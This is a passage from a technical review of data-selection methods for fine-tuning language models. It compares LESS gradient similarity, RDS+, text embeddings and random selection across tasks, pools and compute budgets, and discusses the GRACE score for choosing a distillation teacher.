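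Nayak and colleagues then divided the most similar tenth of the pool into ten groups. LESS similarity still predicted validation loss, but task performance was about the same across all the groups. A developer may therefore have many equally good training sets near the top of the ranking. That would help explain why, for example, rounding the stored gradients to one bit reduces accuracy so little.

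With budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples, LESS gave the lowest validation loss on every task. It also performed best on BIG-Bench Hard, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ was best on GSM8K. Random selection was highly competitive on the coding task at larger budgets. Targeted methods usually beat random selection at small budgets, but their advantage shrank as the budget grew.

Nayak and colleagues repeated the tests with four newer models: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B. LESS similarity still predicted validation loss for all four and remained the best of the three features on most tasks. Its link with task performance was less reliable. The link weakened on BIG-Bench Hard and coding for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which had unusually long pretraining for their size. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B did better without fine-tuning than after training on the selected data. Nayak and colleagues suggest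 that the pool contained nothing useful for the model to learn, or that the model had already seen the benchmark during pretraining.

Changing the pool had a larger effect on the ranking of the features. The researchers took 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection that covers maths, coding, precise instructions and several languages. With this pool, RDS+ and text embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BIG-Bench Hard, coding and GSM8K, but LESS was still consistently better on TyDiQA. Random selection was again competitive at larger budgets.

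### Choosing a teacher

In all the tests so far, much of the pool has little to do with the target task. Choosing between datasets that all address the same task is harder. This problem arises in distillation, where a smaller student model trains on responses written by a larger teacher model. The strongest teacher is not always the best one for a given student.

*In Good GRACEs* studies the choice of teacher model, using 15 teachers from five model families. Students of 1 to 3 billion parameters trained on the teachers' solutions to maths problems from GSM8K or MATH. The researchers, who include LESS co-author Sadhika Malladi, adapted influence scores based on a validation set to rank the teachers, but these scores did not strongly predict how well the students would perform.

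This failure may have occurred because all the teachers answered the same kind of question. If influence scores mainly identify examples that call for the right kind of reasoning, they do little to distinguish between examples that all call for it. Noise in individual scores probably doesn't explain the failure, because a teacher's score combines many examples and random errors tend to average out.

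The paper's own score, GRACE, uses no validation set. It measures how consistent the student's gradients are across a teacher's responses. The method splits a sample of the responses into $C$ parts and computes

$$\text{GRACE}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\big)$$

$\Sigma_i$ describes how large the gradients in part $i$ are in each direction, and $\hat\Sigma_{-i}$ describes how common each direction is in the other parts. The trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of the gradients in the other parts and another for 10%. If we ignore a small smoothing term, a squared gradient of 1 adds about 1.1 to the score if it is in the common direction and 10 if it is in the rare one. A lower score is better, so GRACE penalizes large gradients, especially in directions that are rare in the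 rest of the teacher's responses.

GRACE, a score for choosing teachers, works in almost the opposite way to a raw first-order score, which rises with the length of a gradient that points in a useful direction. For example, Gemma-2 models solved the maths problems well, but their responses produced large gradients in the student and they were relatively poor teachers. GRACE had a rank correlation of up to 0.86 with the students' final performance. Choosing the teacher by GRACE improved the student's performance by up to 7.4% over using the teacher that was best at the task.

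### When training on more data is the better use of compute

Comparing methods at a fixed number of training examples makes sense if the final training run uses most of the compute, but it leaves out the compute used for scoring, which a developer could use for more training instead. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) compare these two options by counting the compute for both scoring and training. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the same four datasets as the LESS pool.

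The table shows the compute used to score the pool, with Llama-2-7B for the last two methods and a small embedding model for the second. The right-hand column compares this with the compute used to train Llama-2-7B on the whole pool once.

| Method | Scoring operations | Equivalent epochs of training |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 × 10⁸ | about 0 |
| Text embeddings | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.01 |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.34 |
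| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.84 |

Training once on a selected 5% of the pool takes only as much compute as 0.05 epochs on the whole pool, so scoring accounts for 97% of the total with LESS. With the same total compute, a developer could train on the entire pool almost twice. Yin and Rush derived the LESS figure from running times reported by Xia and colleagues. The gradient count given earlier comes to more than four epochs, so their figure may well understate the compute LESS needs.

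Among models trained on the same amount of data, LESS consistently performed best. For the same total compute, BM25 and text embeddings were better for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Llama-3-8B gave nearly the same results as Llama-2-7B. LESS and perplexity became competitive only for the 70-billion-parameter model, with a 7-billion-parameter model scoring the examples. There, they beat the methods that need less compute once the training set exceeded 5% of the pool.

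To estimate where the balance changes, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to their results:

$$P = P_0+(\bar P-P_0)\left(1-e^{-\lambda C/C_{\text{full}}}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is performance before training, $\bar P$ is the highest performance the model can reach, and $C$ is the compute for scoring and training together. $C_{\text{full}}$ is the compute for training on the whole pool, and $\lambda$ describes how efficiently a method turns compute into performance. When the curves are extended, the estimated point at which gradient scores become worthwhile is a trained model about ten times the size of the scoring model, compared with about five times for perplexity.

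The formula is only a rough guide. Because $C$ includes scoring, the formula predicts an improvement from computing scores even if no training follows. It also assumes that every method eventually reaches the same performance as training on the full pool, but in the original Mistral-7B results, LESS averaged 59.4 and the full pool 57.0. Random selection averaged 57.1 with 5% of the data, so in that case training on more unselected data did not match the gain from selection. The measured results for the 70-billion-parameter model are better evidence because they don't depend on the formula.

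LESS also needs less compute per task when several tasks share the stored gradients. When Yin and Rush divided the scoring compute among ten tasks, LESS matched the most efficient alternatives for Llama-2-7B on MMLU, and with 20 tasks it beat them. For Llama-2-13B on MMLU, it matched them with five tasks and beat them with ten.

Scoring takes as much compute as 1.84 epochs of training Llama-2-7B. Sharing the scores among ten tasks reduces this to 0.18 epochs per task. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 10.7 times as much compute per token as training Llama-2-7B, so the same scoring compute equals 0.17 epochs of training the larger model. The two results are similar because the number of tasks and the ratio of model sizes are both ten.

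These results apply to training for one epoch. With more epochs, training takes a larger share of the total compute, so the compute used for scoring matters less. The size of the pool also matters. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring 5.8 million examples with RDS+ takes as much compute as training on 1.9 million of them for two epochs. They found RDS+ worthwhile only when the training set had at least about 326,000 examples. For LESS, the equivalent figure would be 8.7 million examples, more than the pool contains.

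Researchers are also trying to make perplexity, which needs no backward pass, more useful for scoring examples. *PPL-Factory* (2026) computes it only over the parts of an example that are characteristic of the task.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which tasks the researchers average over. Ivison and colleagues' experiments on 200,000 examples and Nayak and colleagues' main experiments used nearly the same pool. Both trained Llama-2-7B, used round-robin selection and tested a budget of 10,000 examples. But Ivison and colleagues ranked RDS+ highest overall, while Nayak and colleagues found LESS best on most tasks.

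Their results are more alike on individual tasks. LESS was clearly better on TyDiQA in both studies and did poorly on coding. The results differ on BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K, but Ivison and colleagues found less than a point between the methods on these benchmarks. A different mix of tasks would therefore be enough to change which method did best overall.

TyDiQA is the only benchmark on which LESS outperformed activations and text embeddings in every study that tested them, including with the Dolci pool. The task requires the same skill in nine languages, and the earlier Bengali example showed that gradients can match examples of a skill across languages. LESS may be most useful when the relevant training examples don't look like the validation examples.

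Changing the candidate pool from Tülu to Dolci changed which features worked best, even with the same models and selection rule. Selection helps less when most of the pool is already useful. Nayak and colleagues interpret random selection's strong performance at higher budgets as a sign that both pools are well curated.

Budget size alone doesn't fully explain when selection methods beat random selection. Random selection was competitive when choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 198,000, or about 5%, but Xia and colleagues found a clear advantage for LESS at the same percentage. RDS+ also beat balanced random selection by 3.4 points with 326,000 examples. A large budget probably hurts selection mainly when the pool runs out of relevant examples.

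The original LESS paper may have underestimated activations because of its selection rule. Xia and colleagues combined last-token activations with the maximum rule and scored 3.2 points below random selection. Ivison and colleagues combined last-token activations with round-robin and beat balanced random selection by 3.2 points. Their weighted average added only one more point, so the better representation can't explain most of the change. The pools and tasks also differed, but the maximum rule was a weak choice in the comparison of selection rules described earlier.

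Stronger base models may have less room to improve. In the original results, LESS beat random selection by an average of 3.3 points for Llama-2-7B, 1.9 for Llama-2-13B and 2.2 for Mistral-7B. Other factors also matter, because the lead was slightly larger for Mistral-7B than for Llama-2-13B even though Mistral-7B had the higher average score before fine-tuning. A newer model may also gain little from a pool assembled for older models, whichever examples a method selects.

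Better estimates of validation loss would not remove all the disagreement, because text embeddings sometimes produced better task performance despite a higher loss. Response length may contribute to this. Nayak and colleagues found that LESS selected shorter examples than the other two features on every task, and they suspect that longer examples helped those features at larger budgets. Like Ivison and colleagues, they set budgets by the number of examples, so selecting longer examples also provides more training text. Yin and Rush removed this advantage by setting budgets by the number of tokens, and LESS outperformed text embeddings in their comparison at equal training budgets.
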